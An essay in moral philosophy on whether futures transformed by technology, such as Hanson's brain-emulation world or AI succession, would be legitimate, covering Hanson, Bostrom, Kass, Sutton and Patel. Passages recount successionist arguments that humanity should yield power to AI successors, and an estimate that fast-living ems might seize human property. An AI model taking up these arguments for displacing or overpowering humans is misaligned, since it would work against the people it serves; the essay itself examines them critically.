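# Whether a future humanity unlike today's would be a legitimate outcome of technological change

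## What is being asked, and what could "legitimate" mean here?

Technology has changed how people live, what they value and, to a smaller degree, their bodies, and it may change much more. For several decades philosophers, economists and technologists have argued about whether anyone living now would have good grounds to object to futures in which people have redesigned their own bodies and minds, or in which artificial minds have replaced humanity. The dispute belongs to moral philosophy and is related to older questions about progress, what one generation owes the next, and what makes a political order rightful. Much of it concerns how to treat the fact that many of these futures would disturb people alive today.

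### One disturbing future

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out one such future in unusual detail. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016), he starts from a single technology, in which engineers scan a particular human brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, it behaves much as the original person did, and people can talk with it and persuade it to do a job. Hanson calls it an "em", short for emulation. Because an em is software, its owner can copy it.

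In his scenario, billions or perhaps trillions of ems live in a few hot, crowded cities built of computer racks and cooling pipes, but the ems see a beautiful virtual city. Competition pushes wages down until most ems work at least half their waking hours and can barely afford to exist. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. All the copies of one human form a clan, which is legally responsible for what its members do. An em with a task that takes a few hours will often split off a copy, called a "spur", which does the task and then ends. At any given moment, most ems are spurs. Teammates may read the surface of one another's minds. If an em becomes depressed or lovesick, others may restore a version saved before the trouble began. Ordinary humans live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, and have little say in what happens.

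Hanson does not think the ems would find this horrible. He expects they would treat the ending of a spur as a question of whether to remember an afternoon's work, and would recall agreeing to the purpose they were made for. "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," he writes. Not every reader liked this vision. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Hanson, Horgan quotes The Guardian's description of it as "worthy of Hieronymus Bosch".

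### Four kinds of change

Several different things have changed in the em world, and an objection to one of them may have no force against the others.

Customs and institutions have changed. Ems are organized into clans, and because some run a million times faster than a human and others a million times slower, one em, one vote no longer works. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. Values have changed too. He expects ems to be more religious than people today, more devoted to work and less afraid of death, closer in outlook to subsistence farmers than to the citizens of rich countries. Bodies and minds have also changed. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the robotic body that would feel natural to it is two millimetres tall. Finally, other beings have taken the place that humans used to hold.

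These changes can happen separately. The industrial era overturned customs and values while people's brains stayed much the same. A drug that doubled the human lifespan would change bodies first and perhaps values only later. If a plague killed everyone and left a society of machines running, the machines would have replaced humanity without any person having been transformed.

*Transformation* is change in which existing people or their descendants become different, step by step. *Replacement* is change in which humans die out or dwindle and other beings, such as artificial minds, take their place. Either could end with *posthumans*, beings that descend from humans or were made by them but differ so much in capacities or nature that they are no longer clearly human.

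Writers use "posthuman" loosely. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) applies it to individual beings with indefinitely long healthy lives, intellects far beyond any current human's, and control over their own emotions. *The Future of Humanity* (2009), also by Bostrom, applies it to the condition of a whole civilisation, which might become posthuman through economic and technological growth even if nobody directly modified human nature. A world of uploaded minds, which Hanson calls ems, would almost certainly qualify, for instance because of its population size and its inhabitants' life expectancy. Individual ems are harder to classify, because Hanson holds that nearly all of them would fall close to the normal human range in psychology, but their bodies would be nothing like human ones.

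An em remembers a human childhood, so the change may look like transformation to the em, but it may look more like replacement to the retired humans outside the city. Hanson doubts that the difference matters much. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he asks whether it can really matter so much that some descendants come from "metal and math" and others from sex and parenting. The answer depends on what has to continue for humanity to have survived, which is also disputed.

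### The parties

*Transhumanists* hold that applied science can improve human nature and that people should have broad freedom to use it on themselves and to choose traits for their children. Bostrom defends this position in a 2005 paper. Transhumanists mostly think of the future as something many individuals choose bit by bit, and they hope some version of humanity will continue.

Bostrom, a transhumanist, calls opponents of transhumanism *bioconservatives*, so the label comes from their critics. Leon Kass, the most prominent bioconservative, fears that trying to turn a man into more than a man may dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. Francis Fukuyama's worry is political. He holds that liberal democracy rests on the equal dignity of all human beings, and he doubts that this principle would survive if some people were engineered to be superior.

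*Successionists* go further than the transhumanists and hold that humanity should, or may rightly, give way to artificial successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a successionist symposium held in New York in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Staff from several leading AI companies attended. One of them told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

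These camps overlap. Some of the guests in New York preferred to call themselves transhumanists. Hanson presents his em scenario mainly as a forecast, but in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argued that people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

### Likely, good, legitimate

Whether a future is likely, whether it would be good and whether it would be legitimate are separate questions, but writers on the subject often answer one with evidence about another. For example, someone can dread the em world while believing it is coming, or think it would be a splendid place that has no chance of existing.

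Hanson says he mainly tries to foresee what will be, not what should be, and he allows that behaviour which helps a population to spread may still be bad for the world as a whole. Bostrom draws a similar distinction in *The Future of Humanity*, where he prefers the phrase "technological development" to "progress" because a gain in what people can do may or may not make things go better.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), as holding that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. If succession were inevitable, people would have a reason not to waste effort resisting it, but no reason to welcome it. Death in old age has so far been inevitable too, and few people conclude that it is good.

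In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, suggests that such claims catch on because people who build or watch powerful AI feel a painful tension between their work and its risks, and a story in which human obsolescence is destiny relieves it. He says he is explaining why the idea spreads, not judging whether it is true. His explanation is a reason to be slower to trust the feeling of inevitability, but it does not show that the claims are false.

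Forecasts bear on the moral question in one respect, because they show what the alternatives are. Hanson argues that evolution will continue to shape our descendants unless some authority takes forceful control of almost all reproduction worldwide. If he is right, someone who rejects a strange future cannot simply choose to keep the present forever. The alternative may be a world government with frightening powers, which would also need moral scrutiny.

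A future can be worse than another that was within reach and still be legitimate, in the sense that nobody has grounds to condemn it. Similarly, a town that votes for the duller of two plans makes a poor choice, but one it was entitled to make.

### Two senses of legitimacy

The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) begins by distinguishing a descriptive concept from a normative one. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive concept, by which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. By that measure, the society of Hanson's ems would probably be very legitimate, since most of them are content with it. The normative concept concerns whether power or authority is in fact justified, and people can be wrong about that. Transhumanists, bioconservatives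 and successionists disagree about legitimacy in the normative sense.

Philosophers who share the normative concept of legitimacy still disagree about how it relates to justice. John Rawls treats legitimacy as the weaker demand, so a just institution is always legitimate but a legitimate one may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that a state can be either one without the other. In his account, a state is just if the social order it imposes protects all its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way.

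Pettit's division applies fairly well to whole futures, although no single authority issues the commands in that case, and it gives two senses of "legitimate". An *acceptable outcome* is a future society that, judged by what it is like, there is no sufficient moral reason to reject. A *legitimate process* is a way of reaching a future that, judged apart from the result, respects the claims of those it affects.

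An acceptable outcome can come from a wrongful process. Suppose the inhabitants of an em city are free, prosperous and happy, but its founders created the city by scanning the brains of hospital patients who had refused to be scanned. Life in the city may be unobjectionable, but the founders still wronged the patients.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* can be adapted to illustrate the reverse. In the novel, a handful of controllers keep a drugged and caste-bound population from ever wanting independence. Without the controllers, much the same society could emerge over two centuries if well-informed adults, free to refuse, each traded a little independence of mind for a little contentment, and every generation kept the means to turn back but chose not to use them. It is hard to name anyone this process would wrong, yet the result would still be bleak. Bostrom accepts something close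 to this. He says some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, and he would respond with education and persuasion, because people do not generally lose their right to choose by choosing badly.

Some views judge legitimacy by process alone. According to Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice*, Robert Nozick held that whether a distribution of goods is just depends on its history, that is, on how people acquired and transferred the goods and whether anyone corrected earlier wrongs. Applied to whole futures, such a view would rule out objections to the outcome itself. The voluntary *Brave New World* is a reason to doubt that the view can be extended this way.

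The distinction also separates objections to the process from objections to the outcome. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. This objection concerns the process, and it would hold even if the successors lived magnificent lives. Kass's fear of a contented, enfeebled humanity concerns the outcome, so it would remain even if everyone consented.

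### The argument from past change

Hanson opens *The Age of Em* by telling readers that they would shudder at their farming ancestors' attitudes to slavery, sex and war, and that their own descendants will probably differ from them just as much. Bostrom suggests that a hunter-gatherer shown people who live in cities, buy food in supermarkets and vote in elections might think them posthuman already, yet none of these changes has deprived anyone of moral status. Some historical evidence suggests that people also disapprove of the cultures that succeed their own. In a short post, *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson notes that foragers who lived beside farmers often strongly criticised farming culture, and that farmers did the same to industrial culture.

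Put together, these observations suggest an argument:

1. Past peoples, had they seen our society, would have found much of it disturbing.
2. Their disturbance would not have made our society an unacceptable outcome.
3. We stand to our descendants roughly as those peoples stood to us.
4. So our disturbance at a society of our descendants does not, by itself, make that society an unacceptable outcome.

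The third premise is the one most open to attack, since no earlier change turned anybody into software.

Hanson's own conclusion is even more modest. He compares people who recoil from the future to parents thinking of disowning a child. He advises them to first study the lives of these descendants from the descendants' own point of view, and to listen to what they would say against the present. If someone has done this and still wants to reject them, he replies, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

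It does not follow that every future is acceptable. A villager from 1700, shown the twentieth century, would have recoiled from both women judges and death camps. That horror would not make women judges wrong, and the camps were wrong because of what people did to other people in them, however the villager felt. The argument shows only that we cannot reject a future because it disturbs us, and cruelty, domination and misery are still reasons to reject one. Bostrom, who is as friendly to posthumans as anyone in this debate, treats it as a truism that "Not all change is progress", and he thinks Huxley's imagined society is dreadful.

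The argument also does not apply to the process of change. Hanson reports that farming displaced foraging partly because farmers had the advantage in war. Many foragers took up farming themselves, and a person can be glad of the world that eventually resulted. But the foragers whom farmers killed or drove off had a complaint against those farmers, and the comfort of people living ten thousand years later does not answer it.

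## Why might discomfort with a future society not be decisive?

Hanson's version of the argument from past change depends on the difference between core values and mere opinions. *On Disowning Descendants* imagines parents whose child refuses to fight in their nation's war, or takes a job with a cigarette manufacturer. Hanson thinks that before they cut the child off, they should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. A father who prizes patriotism because he prizes courage might find that his son's refusal to fight took a good deal of courage. To know that, he has to look closely at how his son lives and listen to him.

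Hanson wants people to treat forecasts of strange futures the same way. He adds that a strange era might contain far more creatures who think their lives are worth living, and might be much better at keeping civilisation from going extinct. But he grants that someone who fights such a future may be staying true to their core values.

The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because few people can tell which of their values are core. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a debate about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Someone may not mind if people forget a particular song, so long as they still like hip-hop, or if hip-hop ends, so long as there is music. They may even let music go if people still enjoy something complex and expressive that takes skill. Hanson could find no principle for choosing where to stop. Grace answered that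 people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value. If Hanson is right, a parent who cannot tell core values from revisable opinions cannot finish the inquiry he recommends.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, criticizes a cruder version of the argument, which holds that because our ancestors were wrong to be shocked, we should approve in advance of whatever our descendants come to value. Alexander thinks people can say this only because they imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story about a prosperous spacefaring society in which rape is legal and people regard opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Hanson does not approve of the future in advance, and Alexander credits him with describing one that upsets even open-minded people. But Alexander also asks whether people may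 admit that their values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them, which Hanson's concession seems to allow.

### Have people really changed so much?

The argument starts from the claim that past peoples would have found much of our society disturbing. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan says he sees "a largely constant human nature". He finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones.

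This is fairly weak evidence. The old plays and histories people still read are mostly the ones in which later readers recognised themselves. Caplan also measures whether he can understand the people of the past, not whether they would approve of him. Modern audiences can easily follow *The Taming of the Shrew*, but many leave uneasy about how the husband treats his wife.

Lantz also paraphrases a debate in which Hanson lists what the ancients would probably hold against us. We have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring family lineages. We talk back to our elders and to authority, indulge ourselves, put romance ahead of devotion to family, and destroy nature on a large scale. His opponent, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, expected the shock to be temporary. He argued that many old values served prosperity and social order, and that a worshipper of Apollo might be fine with giving up worship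 on learning that there was no longer any practical reason for it. Hanson replied that people mostly do not experience their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to some further end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggests in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that Benjamin Franklin, brought to the present, would probably agree that life had improved but still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. If most visitors from the past would react this way, we have reason to distrust our first reaction to a strange society, but much less reason to distrust an objection that someone still holds after a long and careful look.

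If, as Caplan claims, human nature stayed constant through the rise of farming and industry, then the past is a poor guide to a future in which technology may change human nature.

### Judging by values that the change produced

The next step in the argument is that our society is not an unacceptable outcome just because it would have disturbed our ancestors. Most people find this obvious, probably because they are glad that nobody stopped the changes that led to them. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith points out that this gladness proves little, since nearly anyone will be glad that the process that created them did not produce someone with different values instead. This would be true even of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, if we accidentally set off a future full of them.

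Simple mathematics supports him. Suppose each generation shifts every one of a society's values slightly up or down at random. The typical distance between two generations' values then grows with the square root of the number of generations between them. Judging by their own values, people would think their ancestors from 25 generations ago were about five times as far from the truth as their parents, and those from 100 generations ago about ten times as far. History would look to them like gradual progress toward the truth, even though nothing had guided it.

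History does not look quite like random drift. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who observes that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, execution and women's suffrage have all moved in the same direction in nearly every country, and that the changes fit a single coherent outlook. Societies drifting at random would have diverged. But the common direction may have causes other than moral insight. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that rich, peaceful societies make it easier to empathise with others. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, suggests a more practical approach, which is to state a plausible moral standard and check whether a development such as the spread of human rights meets it. That works for people who share the standard, but someone from 1700 could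 apply his own and find that the world had declined.

Carlsmith proposes a better test, which is whether the people of the past would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but on one traditional view he would have changed his mind if somebody had explained to him why no one is by nature another person's property. On that view, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he holds that values changed mainly through competition and new circumstances, and that reasoning played little part. He therefore faces a dilemma. If the Greeks would have come to share our values, their case gives us no reason to accept a future that we would still find horrifying after full reflection. If they would have stayed horrified, it is unclear why their case should persuade us to let such a future happen.

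Carlsmith's criticism refutes the idea that we can see past critics were simply wrong. But the argument from past change depends only on the weaker claim that a society isn't unacceptable just because someone finds it disturbing. That claim is easier to judge by looking at one person's complaints.

### A farmer of 1700

A churchgoing farmer from Somerset in 1700, who rented forty acres from a squire and had buried two of his six children, would immediately be delighted by some of what he saw if he spent a month there today. Children hardly ever die, and there is fresh fruit in March. He would also have complaints, and different complaints would deserve different answers.

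A visitor from the past finds a woman presiding over a court, and he notices that nobody takes his hat off to anybody. He believes women lack the judgement to preside. Most people today would tell him he is mistaken, and they could give him reasons that do not depend on modern taste. A few weeks in the public seats would also give him evidence against his belief.

Sex outside marriage shocks him too. In his village it often led to a hungry child and an expense for the parish. Contraception and public support have removed much of that harm, so a large part of his objection no longer applies, much as Mowshowitz expects of old values that served a purpose.

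His complaint about the half-empty church is harder to dismiss. If he is right that unbelief sends people to hell, it is the most serious complaint anyone could make against the modern world. People reject it because they think he is wrong about hell or, if they share his faith, because they doubt that social pressure can save souls, not because of when he was born.

Then he visits a pig farm. He has killed pigs every autumn of his adult life and is not sentimental about them, but he has never seen a shed that holds thousands of them on bare slats until slaughter. He asks about the old people and learns that many spend their last years among paid strangers. Somebody tells him that a few governments together hold thousands of bombs, each able to destroy a city. He objects to all three, as do many people alive today, and we may have to admit that he is right.

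This sorting relies on present-day judgement, so the circularity that Carlsmith describes remains. But several of the complaints count against us, so the result does not simply favour the present. It helped to ask whether a complaint rested on a false belief, and whether the farmer could point to somebody whom the new arrangement harmed. His discomfort did not help, because he may have felt much the same in the courtroom as at the pig farm.

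Hanson's own historical cases also include fears that proved justified. Early farmers were sicker than foragers, did harder and more tedious work, and lived with more inequality. Foragers had good reason to look down on farming, and this remained true for thousands of years. Hanson sometimes tries to make a disturbing prospect less so by showing how common it has been. When he predicts that ems will earn barely enough to exist, he reminds readers that nearly all humans lived that way until a few hundred years ago. Caplan asks whether middle-class parents would feel better to hear that their child would share the fate of almost every animal that ever lived. In a second exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that he had only called the fact worth remembering, and that it was not his job to make readers like the future. Caplan thought he was retreating to a safer claim. Whatever Hanson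 intended, past poverty was bad even though it was common.

### Who counts as a descendant?

The next step in the argument is that we are to our descendants roughly what the farmer is to us. Caplan objects to Hanson's use of "descendants" for ems, because to him, and he believes to almost everyone, the word means biological humans. He also says that Hanson claims to set the philosophy of mind aside but bases the whole book on the assumption that ems are as human as anyone else. As evidence, he notes how little of the book is about the biological humans who are still alive.

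Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis. He wrote that a book that kept saying "machines that act like humans" would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans in the em era. Caplan found the second claim bizarre, because in Hanson's scenario those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

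The underlying disagreement is about consciousness. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports that Caplan does not think robots can be conscious. If Caplan is right, nobody in the em cities enjoys or suffers anything. This disagreement also leads them to judge extinction very differently. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson rated futures from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to humans continuing without AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage, and a 4.9 to reaching it and having biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan replied that such an extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the scale measures the value of the entire future. The history of farming and industry cannot settle whether ems would be conscious, because nobody doubts that people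 were conscious both before and after those changes.

Hanson later argued in Quillette that AI systems in general are literally our descendants. He defined a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and claimed that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Engineers are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art and law, and those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the systems they help build. Hanson therefore concludes that fighting them for being strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake".

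Even if Hanson's definition is sound, an evolutionary mistake need not be a moral one. Several fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, which natural selection would favour. Hanson also compares people who fear AI minds with people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case the space-dwellers became dominant. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace replied that travel into a wider space of possible minds might change the travellers so much that nothing they did would have any value to those who stayed behind. Hanson doubts that AIs would become so unrecognisable, because people are making them in their own image. His case therefore depends on how much of the human outlook AIs will inherit, which calling them descendants does not establish.

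### Sutton and Patel

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast episode, Sutton argued in four steps to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
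3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said this could turn out well or badly, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would see succeeding as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also described it as a stage in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but the makers of a designed mind would understand it and could change it. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

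He said that whether to regard the successors as part of humanity is "our choice". We can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. He found this puzzling, because people hold their view so strongly that it hardly seems like something they could choose.

Patel accepted the four steps but replied that counting the successors as family would not be enough to make anyone comfortable, because people would also worry about some future humans. The Nazis were human, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed about handing them power. He added that with AI, people would be handing a great deal of power very quickly to entities they do not fully understand.

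Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. He suggested that much depends on how people feel about change, and that people who think the present is very good will be more suspicious of change. He thinks the present is "pretty bad" and humanity's record poor, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian in the 1900s who agreed that the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

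Patel has the stronger argument here. A bad present makes it easier for a change to be an improvement, but it does not show that any particular change is one. Sutton also needs a standard for judging humanity's record to be poor. If he objects to war and cruelty, for example, then by the same standard, successors who were more warlike or cruel would be worse.

Sutton then warned against feeling entitled, as though humans should always have things their way because they were here first. He thinks people have more control over their own lives and families than over the distant future. He also thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the future go one particular way, because others will want something else and conflict will follow. Patel compared shaping the future to raising children. He said parents should not plan for a son to become president, but they can reasonably try to give him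 good values in case he does. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel did not think so, but he said parents teach honesty and a refusal to do harm without first settling what true morality is. Sutton accepted the comparison and added that change should be voluntary, which is a condition on the process rather than the outcome. He said children will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

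### What inevitability would leave open

None of Sutton's four steps is a claim about whether succession would be right, so they cannot show that it would be legitimate. His conclusion also covers a very wide range of futures, from people with improved memories to a world with no people in it. Even if one of these futures has to happen, it does not follow that any particular one does, or that it has to happen in a particular way. By 1850, for example, it may have been inevitable that railways would cross North America, but the government could still have kept its treaties with the peoples whose land the tracks crossed.

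If succession is bound to come, nobody is to blame for failing to prevent it, but people who bring it about by wronging others are still to blame for those wrongs. Similarly, a doctor who cannot save a dying patient has done nothing wrong, but a nephew who hastens the death to get an inheritance cannot defend himself by saying that the patient was going to die anyway.

There are also reasons to doubt that succession is inevitable. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz agrees with Sutton that people should choose carefully which future to pursue, but he rejects the assumption that humans will always be unable to coordinate. Hanson, who welcomes strange futures, worries that humans may coordinate too well. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that the public saw a nuclear-powered future coming fifty years ago and in effect voted against it, and that something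 similar has happened more recently with human genetic engineering. He thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance. If people can block changes in this way, succession depends partly on what they decide, and they need reasons for choosing either way.

### Faster, deeper, harder to undo

The changes that Hanson and Sutton describe may also differ in kind from those that separate the farmer from us, partly because of their speed. In Lantz's account, Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the forager era and about every thousand years in the farming era, and now doubles about every fifteen years. He expects the rate of change to rise more than fiftyfold within roughly a century. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that, as a result, generations with clashing values will increasingly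 be alive at the same time, and the younger ones will have more power. Unlike the farmer, who never had to live under our laws, people alive now might have to live under their successors' laws, so their objections could include complaints about how those successors treat them.

Speed also magnifies risk. Hanson hopes that ems will leave humans in peace, much as workers today leave retirees alone. Caplan notes that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in that year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he was offering a reasonable hope and few guarantees.

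Future change may go deeper as well. Industrialization changed what people wanted but left the way their brains produce wants mostly as it was. Alexander points out that ems' minds could be edited. An employer might keep workers on a simulated stimulant that left them unable to let their attention wander, or control the part of the mind that produces feelings of reward. This weakens Hanson's advice to see a future society through the eyes of its typical residents. A parent who listens to a grown child learns something because the child could have been unhappy and said so. If an employer has built workers to love their work, their testimony that they love it is very poor evidence that their lives are good. Hanson himself makes a disturbing prediction in *On Evolved Values*, where he argues that with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably come to know that they simply value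 having more descendants.

Some of these changes might also be permanent. People still share the farmer's better complaints, and they campaign against crowded pig sheds and nuclear weapons with some success. They can do so because modern societies can still change their values. Lock-in, a state in which nobody can change certain values or institutions any longer, would end that.

Past changes were often hard to reverse too. Once farming had raised the population, the farmers' grandchildren could not have gone back to foraging, because there were too many of them to feed that way. But they could still object to how they lived, and over the centuries some of their descendants changed parts of it. If the designers of a future population removed its capacity to object, nobody in it could do the same.

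## Is discomfort ever evidence that something is wrong?

Discomfort can be evidence about whether a future is acceptable without settling the question. If bad futures disturb people more often than good ones do, someone who feels disturbed has at least some reason to worry. How much reason depends on how reliably discomfort indicates real faults, and Leon Kass thinks that in important cases it is more reliable than argument.

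### Kass on repugnance

Kass (1998) made his case in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, when the US Congress was considering bans on cloning people. He observes that most people find human cloning revolting and cannot say why. He grants that "Revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But in crucial cases, he says, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples include incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thinks no argument can fully account for people's horror at these things, and that this is no reason to trust the horror less. In his view, explaining what is wrong with incest purely by the genetic risks of inbreeding would miss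 most of it.

Kass concludes that widespread revulsion counts as evidence of a violation until someone rebuts it. He puts the whole burden of argument on those who would dismiss the revulsion as timidity or superstition.

Discomfort can be evidence that something is wrong, because people often notice a problem before they can say what it is. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse an hour before the monitors show it. But we trust her hunch because she has watched hundreds of patients and found out each time whether she was right. Nobody has had that practice with human clones, let alone with cities of emulated minds.

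Repugnance also has a poor record as a moral guide. Many white Americans once felt it at marriages between black and white people, and they too might have said that the feeling went deeper than argument. Kass therefore needs a way to tell when repugnance can be trusted. He says that cloning revolts us because it violates things we "rightfully hold dear", but his opponents dispute that we hold them rightfully. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* summarises a broader objection from some opponents, that disgust is an evolved response to dangers like spiders and should not influence public policy. But an evolved response can still be reliable. Fear of heights evolved too, and it is often correct. Still, our disgust could not have evolved to respond accurately to beings that did not exist.

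Besides appealing to repugnance, Kass argues that cloning would confuse a child's sense of identity, turn procreation into manufacture, and give parents despotic control over who their child is. Other people can examine these arguments, some of which depend on predictions that could turn out false. Repugnance was useful in giving Kass a reason to look for these arguments, but he claims much more for it than that.

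### Bostrom's two fears

Bostrom replies to Kass and his allies by separating the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the people who did it from the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else.

Kass has the first fear, and asks people to respect human nature as a special gift. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts also include cancer, malaria, dementia and our tendencies to murder and cheat, so people have to judge for themselves which ones to keep. He also points out that "dignity" can mean either moral status, a right to a basic level of respect, or excellence of character, which people already have in very different amounts. He sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. He argues that respecting posthumans would not leave less respect for humans, since Western societies extended full moral status to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else.

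The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and they want heritable genetic modification treated as a crime against humanity. Bostrom replies that laws already keep the peace among people of very unequal abilities. For example, the tallest 90 per cent of people could gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. He adds that enhancement would probably produce a continuum of people rather than two camps. His reply is good for people who live somewhat longer or think somewhat faster, but weaker for brain emulations that think a thousand times faster than any human. Bostrom accepts that anyone who creates a being capable of taking over the planet must first make sure that it is humane.

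Discomfort is especially poor evidence for the second fear. A hideous being may be harmless, and a charming one may be dangerous.

Bostrom also gives an example of discomfort that misled people. In the 1970s, critics of in vitro fertilization predicted that children would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned they came from a test tube. That prediction was entirely false. He suspects such critics of a double standard. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, he says, nobody would want to ban it for fear that the children would feel programmed by their parents.

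### The reversal test

Kass describes a friend's challenge meant to expose this sort of double standard. If humans naturally reproduced without sex and an inventor now proposed sexual reproduction, would Kass defend the asexual way because it was natural? He answered that human life could never have arisen without sex, since only the simplest organisms do without it, and sexual desire helped make higher animals social. But that only explains how sex made us what we are, and doesn't show that a child produced without it would lack anything.

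Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) turned this kind of challenge into a general procedure for detecting *status quo bias*, a preference for a state of affairs merely because it is the present one. Suppose a safe, cheap drug would raise the healthy human lifespan from 80 years to 100, and someone thinks the overall results would be bad because people would get bored and old leaders would never retire. The test then goes as follows.

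1. Ask the objector about a change in the opposite direction. Would it be good to lower the lifespan to 60?
2. If the objector says yes, there is no sign of bias. They simply think people already live too long.
3. If the objector says no, they are committed to the view that 80 is better than either alternative.
4. Ask why the best value should happen to be the present one. Lifespan could take a great many values, and very few of them can be better than the values on both sides.
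5. If the objector has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass led, came close to applying this test to its own view. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that very long lives might lose some of their worth, and asked whether people should therefore undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour doing so, but also denied that the present lifespan is ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject. If shorter lives would be worse and the present length is not ideal, longer lives are the obvious place to look for an improvement.

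Opponents of enhancement can pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose in their children. He also seems to think parents already have too much control, so he would welcome a change in the opposite direction.

Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing a trait can still have a good reason, such as that evolution has already found the best balance. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size. The argument works only if the trait does the same job today as it did in the Stone Age, with the same trade-offs, and evolution has had time to find the best value. What helped our ancestors reproduce must also be what makes our lives go well. The argument fails for a sweet tooth because sugar is no longer scarce. It probably fails for lifespan too, since a gene can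 spread without benefiting people in their eighties.

Another good answer is that making the change would be too much trouble. The metric system is better than feet and pounds, but switching may not be worth the disruption for Americans. Similarly, Bostrom and Ord see no point in making everyone four inches taller, because clothes, cars and buildings fit people as they are and nobody would gain much. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, but most of that disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

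Finally, the objector can appeal to risk. If the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, it may be wise to avoid change even if the present state is not the best one. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can also be good. They imagine a tribe of australopithecines, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or poetry, but australopithecines are now extinct, so none of them can enjoy either. The appeal to risk is strongest when a mistake would be permanent.

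### The double reversal test

Judging whether the drawbacks and risks outweigh the benefits requires intuition, which might also be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore designed a second test, which they work through for intelligence and sketch for lifespan.

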